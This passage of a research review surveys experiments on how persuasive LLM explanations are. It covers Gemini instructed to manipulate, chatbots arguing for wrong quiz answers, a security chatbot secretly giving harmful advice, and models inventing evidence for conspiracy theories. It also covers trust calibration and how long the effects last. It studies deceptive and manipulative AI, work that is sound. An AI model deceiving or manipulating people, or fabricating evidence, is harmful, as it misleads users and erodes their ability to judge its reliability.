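In each of three fields, the researchers measured whether people became more convinced of a view they already leaned toward, whether they changed sides, and whether they took two kinds of action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. They reported a clear advantage for the manipulative instructions over the honest ones on only two of these 12 outcomes. More people became surer of the fund they already preferred, and more people switched supplements. There was no clear advantage in the policy conversations, even though Gemini used manipulative techniques in 30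 percent of its replies when told to and in 9 percent otherwise. People were less likely to be persuaded when it appealed to fear or guilt.

Compared with the flip cards, Gemini was most effective on finance and least effective on health. The version told not to deceive strengthened people's preferences for a supplement less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues warn that the comparison between fields may be misleading. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements. Gemini's safeguards on health topics may also have made it less engaging, and participants found it more repetitive on those topics.

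Results also varied by country, and those from India differed significantly from those from the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, people in India were less likely to become surer of their views but more likely to agree to act on them. The experiments on headlines, quizzes and conspiracy theories recruited only Americans, so they can't show whether their results hold elsewhere.

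### Comparing the fields

The table shows these results alongside the main ones from the experiments described earlier. An asterisk marks wrong explanations that were the model's own mistakes. Figures with a plus or minus sign are changes, and a dash marks an empty cell.

| Field and study | Persuader | Measure | Honest text | Deceptive or wrong text | Starting belief controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
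| Headlines, Danry and colleagues | GPT-3, fixed text | Absolute belief change, scale of 1 to 5 | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.68 to 0.94 | Measured, but not adjusted for |
| Trivia, Danry and colleagues | GPT-3, fixed text | Absolute belief change, scale of 1 to 5 | – | – | Measured, but not adjusted for |
| Quiz, Liu and colleagues | Claude, chat | Accuracy, compared with solo control | +12.2 points | −15.1 points | Solo control, 70% right |
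| Reasoning problems, Jones and colleagues | GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, chat | Switching to the AI's answer, at 50% and 90% confidence | 83% and 77% | 82% and 60% | Yes, by confidence |
| Conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues | GPT-4o, chat | Belief shift, scale of 0 to 100 | −12.1 | +13.6 | Yes, average of 55 |
| Fact-checking, Si and colleagues | GPT-3.5, fixed text | Accuracy, compared with claim only | +26 points | −14 points* | Control group, 61% and 49% right |
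| Reading comprehension, Parrish and colleagues | Human writers, fixed text | Accuracy, compared with excerpts only | – | – | Both sides shown together |
| Medical answers, Shekar and colleagues | GPT-3, fixed text | Share of answers judged valid | 95% | 87%* | No |
| Dermatology, Chanda and colleagues | LLM with citations | Changing an answer after disagreement | 64% | 35%* | First answer, but not confidence |
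| Purchases, Sabour and colleagues | GPT-4o, chat | Rating of best or targeted option, ten-point scale | +1.0 | +1.5 | Measured, but not adjusted for |
| Personal problems, Sabour and colleagues | GPT-4o, chat | Rating of best or targeted option, ten-point scale | +1.0 | +1.4 | Measured, but not adjusted for |
| Policy, finance and health, Akbulut and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, chat | Odds of changing belief or acting, compared with flip cards | – | – | Partly, by initial side |

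The trivia cells are empty because Danry and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation only for headlines. The reading comprehension cells are empty because no participant saw only one side's argument, and the policy, finance and health cells are empty because those questions had no right answer to argue for. None of these studies had an LLM deliberately argue to doctors for a wrong diagnosis.

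Many of the differences between rows may have nothing to do with the field. Judging headlines and checking claims from Wikipedia are similar tasks, yet deceptive explanations had the larger effect on headlines and correct explanations had the larger effect on Wikipedia claims. People started out mostly right about the headlines but close to chance on the Wikipedia claims. The false explanations of headlines were also deliberate, while the wrong fact-checks were mistakes that sometimes contradicted themselves. The large advantage for correct advice in dermatology may also have another cause, because the questions the model got wrong may have differed from the rest.

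Researchers can isolate the effect of a property more easily when it varies while the questions stay the same. Knowledge varied this way in the mammogram study, where very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the means of checking varied, and adding the passages to a wrong explanation raised accuracy by only eight points, which could be due to chance. But researchers can't vary whether a question is about a settled fact without changing the question, and people may also know less about the new question, as with the forecasts in the quiz.

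## Trust in an adviser that is sometimes deceptive

People tend to return to the same chatbot, so they can judge its next answer partly by how often it has been right before. This could protect them from a deceptive AI, but only if they notice that it has misled them several times and stop following its advice.

### What people can learn from

The clearest signal of whether to trust an adviser is feedback that reveals the right answer. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in everyday life is often late or hard to interpret. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the chatbot's advice, and some historical and political questions are never settled.

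People who get no feedback can still judge an adviser by comparing its answers with what they already know. Jones and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the dates of historical events with the help of an adviser's estimates. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 obviously knows little, but 1778 is close enough to a half-remembered date to earn some trust. An adviser's choice between two options reveals much less about what it knows, and a chatbot can also explain away an answer that looks implausible.

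People also judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), Pescetelli and Yeung found that without feedback, the trust people reported in an adviser depended on agreement, not accuracy, although changes in their confidence reflected both. Agreement is a good guide to accuracy only for people who are usually right themselves. Someone with mistaken views will come to trust an adviser who shares them.

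Finally, an adviser can reveal its deception by being inconsistent. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI's concessions rose from 1.9 percent of first chats about false answers to 13.3 percent of fifth chats, possibly because models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer.

### How much trust an adviser deserves

Trust is calibrated when people rely on advice about as much as its accuracy justifies. Suppose Ines expects a new chatbot to be right 80 percent of the time, but holds this view loosely, as if she had seen it get four questions right and one wrong. If it then gets *r* of *n* further questions right, her estimate of its accuracy should be

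(4 + *r*) / (5 + *n*)

After four wrong answers in a row, the estimate is 4/9, or 44 percent.

Now suppose she is 60 percent sure of an answer and the chatbot disagrees. If its mistakes are unrelated to hers, she can use Bayes' rule to multiply the odds against her own answer by the odds that the chatbot is right. For a new chatbot, this gives (40/60) × (80/20), or about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the chatbot's answer, so she should switch. After four wrong answers, it gives (40/60) × (4/5), or about 0.5 to 1, so she should keep her own.

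The result changes if she considers sabotage. Suppose she initially thought there was a 5 percent chance that someone had told the chatbot to always give the wrong answer. An honest chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time would get four questions in a row wrong only 0.16 percent of the time, so after four wrong answers, sabotage is about 97 percent likely. She should then treat the chatbot's disagreement as strong evidence that she is right. But if the questions were so hard that an honest chatbot would get only half of them right, the probability of sabotage is about 46 percent.

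Real advisers can also change their intentions. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, had 39 people bet on a lottery with the help of video clips of a human adviser. The adviser was consistently helpful at first, and later switched rapidly between helping and misleading. Participants knew that bad advice could be a mistake or could come from an incentive to mislead them. In the researchers' model, people estimate both how helpful the adviser is and how quickly the adviser's intentions change. They then judge the chance that the advice is right by

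*b* = *ζμ* + (1 − *ζ*)*c*

Here *μ* is the participant's belief that the adviser is giving accurate advice, *c* is the recommended option's chance of winning, shown in an on-screen pie chart, and *ζ* is the weight the participant gives the adviser. When people repeated the task two weeks later, most measures of their behavior, including how often they followed the advice, had changed so much that the first session poorly predicted the second.

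*Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* found that players in a similar game with human advisers gave more weight to advice from the more helpful ones. Advisers who said they had wanted to help were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who mainly wanted to increase their own pay. So people can adjust to fairly modest differences in how helpful human advisers are, at least in a simple game where the advice comes without arguments.

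### Track records with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested whether people adjust to an AI that does argue. The table shows the percentage of people the AI persuaded in the last chat, after it had defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four chats. A dash marks a group that the experiment didn't include.

| Experiment | Participant's view before the last chat | Feedback after each chat | AI always right before | AI half right before | AI always wrong before |
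|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | Unsure | no | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | Confident and right | yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3 | Confident and right | no | 38 | – | 48 |
| 4 | Confident, right or wrong | yes | 90 | 55 | – |

With feedback, people quickly learned to doubt an AI that was always wrong. In the first experiment, it persuaded 56 percent of those who disagreed with it in the first chat and 35 percent in the fourth. But in the last chat, which was about a question they were unsure of, it persuaded 61 percent, even though people rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Roughly 40 percent would have switched by chance.

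Without feedback, the track record made no detectable difference. An AI that persuades 90 percent of people can't gain much from a good record, but a bad record could easily have hurt it in the second experiment, and didn't. In the third experiment, the always-wrong AI did slightly better than the always-right one (48 against 38 percent), but the difference wasn't significant. With about 50 people in each group, a good record could still have helped by up to about ten points, compared with the 46-point gap when people got feedback.

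The experiments made it hard for participants to judge the AI without feedback. In every group, the participant was right about two of the first four questions, and the AI agreed with the participant in two of those four chats and disagreed in the other two. How often the AI agreed with them therefore couldn't help participants tell the always-right version from the always-wrong one, so they could judge it only by its arguments.

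People noticed some of these clues. In the first four chats of the second experiment, the always-right AI persuaded 83 percent of those who disagreed with it, while the always-wrong AI persuaded only 53 percent. People also said afterwards that the always-wrong AI had been incorrect more often. Yet they followed it just as readily in the last chat. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

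The effect of a track record doesn't seem to depend on rapport. In the third experiment, bare verdicts with feedback persuaded 25 percent of people after a good record and 6 percent after a bad one. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. People apparently learned from feedback whether the AI's answer was a good predictor of the right one, which they could do without talking to it. A good record may help somewhat more in conversation, but the difference was barely significant for changes in confidence (*p* = .049) and not significant for changes of answer.

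A good record barely made human advisers more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, they persuaded 51 percent of people after being right every time and 45 percent after being right half the time, while GPT-5 persuaded 90 and 55 percent. One likely reason is that many of the humans defended right answers badly. In 35 percent of the chats in which they argued for the truth, they made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 made false statements in about 5 percent of such chats. People thought the always-right humans and the always-right AI had made errors about equally often, but rated the AI more reliable (5.4 against 4.3 out of 7).

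### Whether trust can grow

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of those who disagreed with it in the first chat, when it had no track record. After four correct answers with feedback, it persuaded 90 percent, which wasn't a significant increase. In the second experiment, people who never got feedback followed the AI about as often as people in the first experiment who had seen it answer correctly four times.

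The high starting point is well supported, but the claim that trust doesn't grow is less so. In the fourth experiment, the AI argued for the truth in most of those first chats but in only half of the last ones, which made the last chats harder to win. When Jones and colleagues used only first chats in which the AI was as likely to be wrong as right, the gain after a perfect record was about the same size as the loss after a mixed one. The AI's success rate rose from 74 to 90 percent after a perfect record (*p* = .041) and fell from 74 to 55 percent after a mixed record.

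The third experiment also supports this. Without feedback, the AI persuaded 38 to 48 percent of people. With feedback, it persuaded 67 percent after a good record and 21 percent after a bad one. By a rough calculation, the difference between 67 and 38 percent is three standard errors. Feedback may also have made people more willing to follow any adviser, because it showed them that some of their most confident answers were wrong, but that can't explain why the AI persuaded fewer people after a bad record.

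*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) also found that trust grew as people watched a system perform accurately, and dropped right after they relied on it and did worse as a result. The most likely explanation for the different findings is that people started with different levels of trust. People who are unsure of an answer follow a new chatbot about nine times in ten, so their trust can hardly rise and can mostly only fall. Those who are confident in a right answer are more resistant at first, but a good record can make them less so.

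### Mistakes and intentions

In the example with Ines, four errors deserve a different response if they were deliberate. An adviser that makes mistakes is still somewhat useful, but one that always tries to mislead is useful only to people who do the opposite of what it recommends.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated error and deliberate instruction about equally likely, whatever the AI's record. The ratings were 4.3 and 4.2 out of 7 when the AI was always right, both 4.9 when it was right half the time, and both higher still when it was always wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at distinguishing ignorance from malice, and may treat an AI that is working against them as merely error-prone.

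This is plausible, but the ratings don't prove it. Participants could give both explanations a high score, and someone who has seen four wrong answers and knows nothing else about the AI has good reason to do so. In the third experiment, people who chatted without feedback rated the always-wrong AI as more deceptive than the always-right one, but their suspicion didn't change what they did.

### Growing resistance in the quiz

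In the quiz experiments by Liu and colleagues, people seemed to learn without feedback. They found out the right answers only at the end of the study, but became harder to deceive over the ten questions. Compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by 1.58 percentage points per question, or about 14 points from the first question to the last. Compliance with its right answers fell by only 0.45 points per question, which wasn't significant. DeepSeek's results were similar, with declines of 1.29 and 0.43 points. Human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

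A gradual, general loss of trust in Claude should have lowered compliance by similar amounts for right and wrong answers. People who took the quiz alone got about 70 percent right, so if quiz takers had stopped listening to Claude altogether, compliance would have dropped to about 70 percent for right answers and 30 percent for wrong ones. Both figures are 16 to 18 points below Claude's averages. The much steeper decline for wrong answers suggests that people got better at telling Claude's good arguments from its bad ones. But Liu and colleagues don't report a test of this difference, and by a rough calculation from their *p*-values, it is only about two standard errors for Claude and less for DeepSeek.

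Liu and colleagues also suggest that people may have tired of the chatbots' style. Another model counted an average of 5.3 repetitive features per conversation in Claude's messages, 5.7 in DeepSeek's and 3.1 in those of human persuaders. This difference could explain why only the chatbots lost influence, but a tiresome style should also have made them less persuasive when they argued for right answers.

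The researchers also compared compliance before and after a quiz taker firmly resisted Claude, which they defined as staying at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Overall compliance fell from 72.6 percent before such an episode to 60.5 percent after it. For DeepSeek, it fell from 67.0 to 57.4 percent. With human persuaders, it hardly changed (60.0 and 59.1 percent).

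Some of this drop may be due to who resisted. Knowledgeable people are more likely to resist firmly and early, so they probably gave a larger share of the later answers, and they would have complied less anyway. But this should also have produced a drop with human persuaders, and it didn't. The researchers hadn't preregistered any of these analyses.

### Whether the two findings conflict

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, four wrong answers without feedback did not measurably reduce an AI's influence, whereas in the quiz, wrong answers gradually became less persuasive. Small samples may partly explain the difference. The quiz's decline of 1.58 points per question adds up to about six points over four questions. An AI that is always wrong might lose influence twice as fast as Claude, which was wrong half the time, but even a 12-point drop would be hard to detect with 35 to 50 people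 in each no-feedback group.

People's prior knowledge probably matters more. On 12 of the 54 questions in the first quiz, more than 90 percent of people answering alone were right. Almost everyone knows that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, so a chatbot that argues for "Lassie Armstrong" is easy to catch. Quiz takers could check the chatbot against what they remembered. People couldn't rely on this kind of check for the reasoning problems used by Jones and colleagues, because they were wrong on almost half of the answers they felt surest about. When the AI contradicted them, they had little reason to think that the AI was wrong. Quiz takers could also win money for accuracy, which may have made them more attentive.

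In the quiz, people who had caught a chatbot in a falsehood seemed to trust it less afterwards, while Jones and colleagues concluded that resisting a false claim doesn't make people more skeptical of the adviser. But they compared group averages and didn't report whether the particular people who had resisted the AI became less likely to follow it. Someone could check this, because the data are public.

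### Rare deception after honest advice

An AI that is usually honest and deceives only occasionally is a harder case, because its track record is good. If Ines's chatbot gets its first 20 answers right, her estimate of its accuracy should rise to 24/25, or 96 percent. If it then contradicts an answer she is 90 percent sure of, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that the chatbot is right, and she should switch. A single lie at that point would deceive even someone whose trust is perfectly calibrated. If she later discovered that the answer was wrong, her estimate would fall only to 92 percent, unless she concluded that the chatbot had deceived her deliberately.

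Jones and colleagues tested a short version of this case. In their first experiment, the AI gave four right answers, with feedback, and then gave 24 of the participants a false one, which persuaded 96 percent of them. In the third experiment, after the same record, the AI talked 67 percent of people out of a correct answer they had been very sure of.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to study trust over a longer series of answers. Participants saw 60 made-up questions with answers from a simulated AI, which stated its confidence but gave no reasons. For each answer, they bet up to 10 cents on whether the AI was right, then learned the truth. The AI was normally right about 70 percent of the time and more confident when it was right. For some participants, after ten normal answers, it gave a series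 of wrong answers, all with high confidence, then went back to normal. The wrong answers were simulated errors, but participants could not have told them apart from lies.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Earned after the wrong answers (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 207 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 188 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 193 |
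| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 158 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 147 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 118 |

One wrong answer had no significant effect on bets, as calibrated trust would predict for an isolated error. Five wrong answers lowered bets for the rest of the game, even though the AI gave 45 more normal answers. Because people stayed cautious, they then earned about 4 cents per question instead of 5.2. But bets are an imperfect measure of trust, because people could also bet that the AI was wrong. A low bet therefore means that they felt unable to tell when it was right.

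The study closest to a real attack is small. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. For the first three tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version trained to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four characters or turning off the automatic screen lock. Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Nobody reported suspecting that the researchers had deceived them.

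Participants trusted the chatbot more when its advice was good (34 of 42 ratings) than when it was bad (11 of 28). They were most suspicious of the bad advice on encryption and screen locks, which clashed with what they knew, and least suspicious of the bad advice on antivirus software, which was to install several programs in case one missed something. Some participants followed advice they distrusted. One complained that the chatbot had given no good reason for its password advice, then made a password from the names of a friend and a pet.

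This doesn't show that the honest tasks made people easier to deceive, because no group got bad advice from the start. Participants had no internet access and were told to base their settings on the chatbot's advice, so some may have followed it only because the researchers asked them to. None of these experiments ran a proper test, which would give some people dozens of honest explanations before a single deceptive one and give others the same deceptive explanation at the beginning.

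## Conspiracy beliefs: changes in both directions and how long they last

Conspiracy theories matter to the people who believe them, and believers often have evidence of their own. The first large experiments with chatbots on conspiracy beliefs tested only honest explanations. These changed many people's minds, although psychologists had widely assumed that counterevidence hardly moves believers. In later experiments, chatbots also argued for the theories.

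### Arguing with believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory they found credible and their evidence for it. The AI condensed this into a one-sentence claim, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded people who rated their claim below 50 because they didn't count as believers.

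GPT-4 Turbo then received the person's reasons and rating, and instructions to talk them out of the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Afterwards, everyone rated their claim again.

In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. Of those who discussed their theory, 27 percent ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The drop was 12.3 points in the second experiment and 11.0 in a smaller one with less attentive participants. The effect was weaker but still significant among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

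A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims the AI made in a sample of conversations and found 127 true, one misleading and none false. The explanations were therefore honest in the everyday sense, as well as supporting true conclusions. A sample of this size can't rule out that about 2 percent of all the AI's claims were false.

About 1 percent of participants named a theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. When the AI argued against these theories, it was arguing for a falsehood. Belief in them didn't fall significantly, and the effect differed significantly from the one for false theories. This looks like a truth advantage, but it is based on about two dozen people, and the confidence interval for the effect runs from a 39-point drop to a 52-point rise. Costello, Pennycook and Rand called the comparison between true and false content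 an important open question.

### Replications

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the procedure with 2,193 other believers and changed one feature at a time. In the first of the two new experiments, belief started at an average of about 82, and the table shows how far it fell.

| Version of the conversation | Drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original procedure | 10.9 |
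| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the original. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and by 1.4 in a control group. The difference between the conversation and the single message wasn't significant.

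In the version without evidence, the AI still told people that their theory was false, so this version is close to a verdict without reasons, although the AI used more stories and metaphors instead. If it is a fair substitute for one, the reasons account for about seven of the 11 points. Honest reasons added much less in the experiment on news headlines, at most the equivalent of about four points out of 100, but those were short texts by a much weaker model that knew nothing about the reader.

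People might also change their minds because they see an AI as impartial. To test this, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 participants talk to GPT-4o, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. In the expert group, 45 percent later wrote about their partner as if it were human, and 21 percent suspected an AI. The label made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by ten points, and belief in other claims that experts reject fell by five.

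In the Netherlands and Germany, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite being recognizable as AI. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with an extra drop of about two points in belief. Among people with fairly low trust, belief still fell by almost 11 points.

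The method has also worked on subjects where one might expect more resistance. ADL's *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports reduced belief in theories that often come with prejudice. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when many facts were still unknown.

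In all of these experiments, the AI argued against theories that were almost always false. They show that honest explanations can be very persuasive even when they contradict what people firmly believe, but they can't show whether deceptive explanations would have done better or worse.

### Arguing with the undecided

Costello and colleagues made that comparison in their four experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, mentioned earlier. The experiments included 3,996 Americans, 2,724 of whom talked with GPT-4o in the first three. Participants named a theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. A random half then talked with an AI that argued for the theory, and the rest with one that argued against it. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence for either side, except in the third experiment.

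Only people who rated their theory above 25 and below 75 could take part, so belief had similar room to rise or fall. Believers in the earlier studies started at around 80, so an AI promoting the theory could have raised their belief by only about 20 points.

Choosing undecided people also lets random assignment make the two groups alike. If one AI had talked to firm believers and the other to firm skeptics, both would have had equal room to change people's beliefs, but the groups would have differed in many other ways, including trust in institutions, that could affect how easily people change their minds. However, because the participants started out undecided, the results don't show whether an AI could win over a firm skeptic, which would be the reverse of the experiments with believers.

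The table shows the average change in belief and, where the AI argued for a theory, the share of its supporting claims that an automated fact-check rated as false.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
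| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The standard version of GPT-4o promoted the theories as readily as the version without safeguards, and about as effectively. For both versions, the difference in effect between promoting the theories and arguing against them was small and not significant. The newer models in the last three rows changed people's beliefs more. Claude was better at promoting theories and Gemini at arguing against them, but the average changes across the three models were almost identical, at about 20 points in each direction.

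Making more things up didn't obviously make the models more persuasive. Of the three newer models, Gemini made up the most and raised belief the least, while Claude made up the least and raised it the most. This is weak evidence because there are only three models and they also differ in other ways.

Individual changes could be large. One participant gave a 49 percent chance to the theory that the government sprays chemicals from airplanes to control people's behavior, then a 99 percent chance after GPT-4o supported it with invented evidence.

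### Small increases and large decreases

The average changes were similar in both directions, but the sizes of individual changes were distributed differently. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced small changes. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI convinced many people that their theory might have some merit, and convinced a smaller number to abandon it more or less completely. The fourth experiment showed the same pattern.

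Part of this gap comes from the limits of the scale. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, and nobody who started below 40 could fall by 40. The average starting rating was 55, so more people probably started too high to rise that far than too low to fall that far. If the starting ratings were roughly bell-shaped, with the spread that the paper's effect sizes imply, about a third of people could not have risen 40 points and about a tenth could not have fallen 40. Among the people who could have moved that far, the shares would then be about 18 percent for arguments against the theory and 10 percent for arguments in favor, which is a smaller gap than in the raw figures.

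### How people rated the AI

People found the AI's arguments stronger and more informative when it promoted their theory, and they also rated it as more collaborative. On a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative), it scored 0.83 when arguing for the theory and 0.41 when arguing against it. General trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the deceptive ones (by 0.52 points, compared with 0.37, on a seven-point scale). People thought the AI was about equally unbiased in both cases.

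Costello and colleagues point out that participants had picked theories they found partly credible. An AI that promoted the theory was therefore agreeing with their judgment, whereas one that argued against it was challenging them. The promoting AI's higher ratings may have little to do with deception itself. In the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, the AI that argued against the theories got the better ratings. This contradicts the results of the separate experiments, and Costello and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

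### Telling the AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9 when it argued for the conspiracy theories. It still lowered belief by almost as much as before when it argued against them, and that effect was more than twice as large as the increase.

Two things made the AI less successful at promoting theories. In about 15 percent of conversations, it didn't really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the others, the AI did argue for the theory, but had only 64 percent of the standard model's effect. Based on Costello and colleagues' figures, belief would have risen by about 7.6 points if the AI had always argued for the theory with this reduced effect. This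 suggests that about four of the seven points lost came from weaker arguments and three from changing sides, although Costello and colleagues attribute the loss largely to changing sides.

Even among comparable conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, arguing for the theories was 3.1 points less effective than arguing against them (*p* = .045), though this analysis was exploratory. The comparison with the standard model also wasn't randomized. The researchers recruited the participants separately, and those in the third experiment were 11 years younger on average. However, arguing against the theories had about the same effect in all three experiments, so the new participants weren't simply harder to persuade.

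GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved as if it had received such an instruction, even though its instructions let it invent evidence. It tried to promote the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and 3.6 percent of its claims in those conversations were false. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied 88 to 97 percent of the time. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can choose among models, so one model's refusal protects only the people who talk to it.

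### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After arguments against the theory, the percentage of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 points, and the percentage who would publish one opposing it rose by 22 points. After arguments for the theory, the percentage who would publish a supporting post rose by about nine points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite statistically significant, and hardly changed with Gemini.

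Belief had moved about equally far in both directions with these models, so belief alone can't explain the difference. The conversations that opposed the theory affected posts more, even among people whose own belief had not moved toward the AI's position. Costello and colleagues think people are careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone half convinced of a theory by a chatbot may keep it private, and someone who has just heard strong objections may not post about it even if they still believe it. The posts were hypothetical because the researchers didn't want to cause anyone to spread conspiracy theories.

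### Correcting a planted belief

Before they left, all the participants who had heard arguments for a theory read that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level. The participant who had become 99 percent sure about the chemical spraying finished at 10 percent.

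In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against their theory also talked to the correcting AI. Those arguments still had an effect afterward, so the second conversation didn't simply return people to their original beliefs.

This correction had advantages that most corrections lack. It came within minutes, followed an admission that the first AI may have misled people, and addressed the specific claims each person had heard. Outside an experiment, people deceived by a chatbot usually don't find out, and a general article about the theory may not mention the evidence that convinced them. The experiment shows that a correction can remove a planted belief right away, but not how long the belief would last if nobody corrected it.

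### How long the effects of honest arguments last

Costello, Pennycook and Rand contacted the participants in their first experiment again after ten days and two months. Belief in the theories had not changed significantly since the conversation ended. At two months, the estimated change was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of about two points in either direction. About 14 percent of people didn't complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points. The conversations had also lowered belief in 15 other conspiracy theories by about three points on average, and most of this effect remained after two months.

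The effects of corrections don't usually last this long. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites research from the US, Britain and Canada in which the effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 disappeared within weeks. In other studies of AI persuasion, the effects also faded more than Costello, Pennycook and Rand found.

In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI corrected people's misconceptions. Ten days later, their belief in the misconception was 29 points lower than that of people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. After two months, the gap was 20 points. Belief among people who had read a textbook passage instead was in between, and after two months it no longer differed significantly from belief among those the AI had corrected.

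*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has the longest follow-up. Its researchers contacted 2,782 people five to ten months after a conversation that had changed their attitudes. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

| Study | What the AI did | Earlier effect | Later effect | Time of the later measurement |
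|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Argued against conspiracy theories | 16.8 points | No significant change | 2 months |
| *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* | Corrected misconceptions | 29 points (at 10 days) | 20 points | 2 months |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Argued for a position | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |

The differences between these studies could come from the length of the delay or the subject. A conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, and someone who learns that their main evidence for it is wrong may have no reason to believe it again. An attitude depends on many considerations, and people keep hearing new ones.

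A corrected belief can also last without making people better at spotting new falsehoods. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged news with an AI's help over several weeks. Their accuracy rose by 21 points while they had help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15 points, mainly because they missed more false ones. The researchers suspect that people had come to rely on the AI and were checking less for themselves.

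### Whether deception lasts as long

No study has done a long follow-up on false beliefs that people formed from deceptive AI explanations. Before the session ended, Costello and colleagues corrected everyone they had misled, so they could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Liu and colleagues list the lack of a follow-up as a limitation of their quiz, and the experiments on headlines and reasoning problems also ended with the session. The main obstacle is ethical, because researchers would have to leave people deceived for two months to find out whether a false belief lasts that long.

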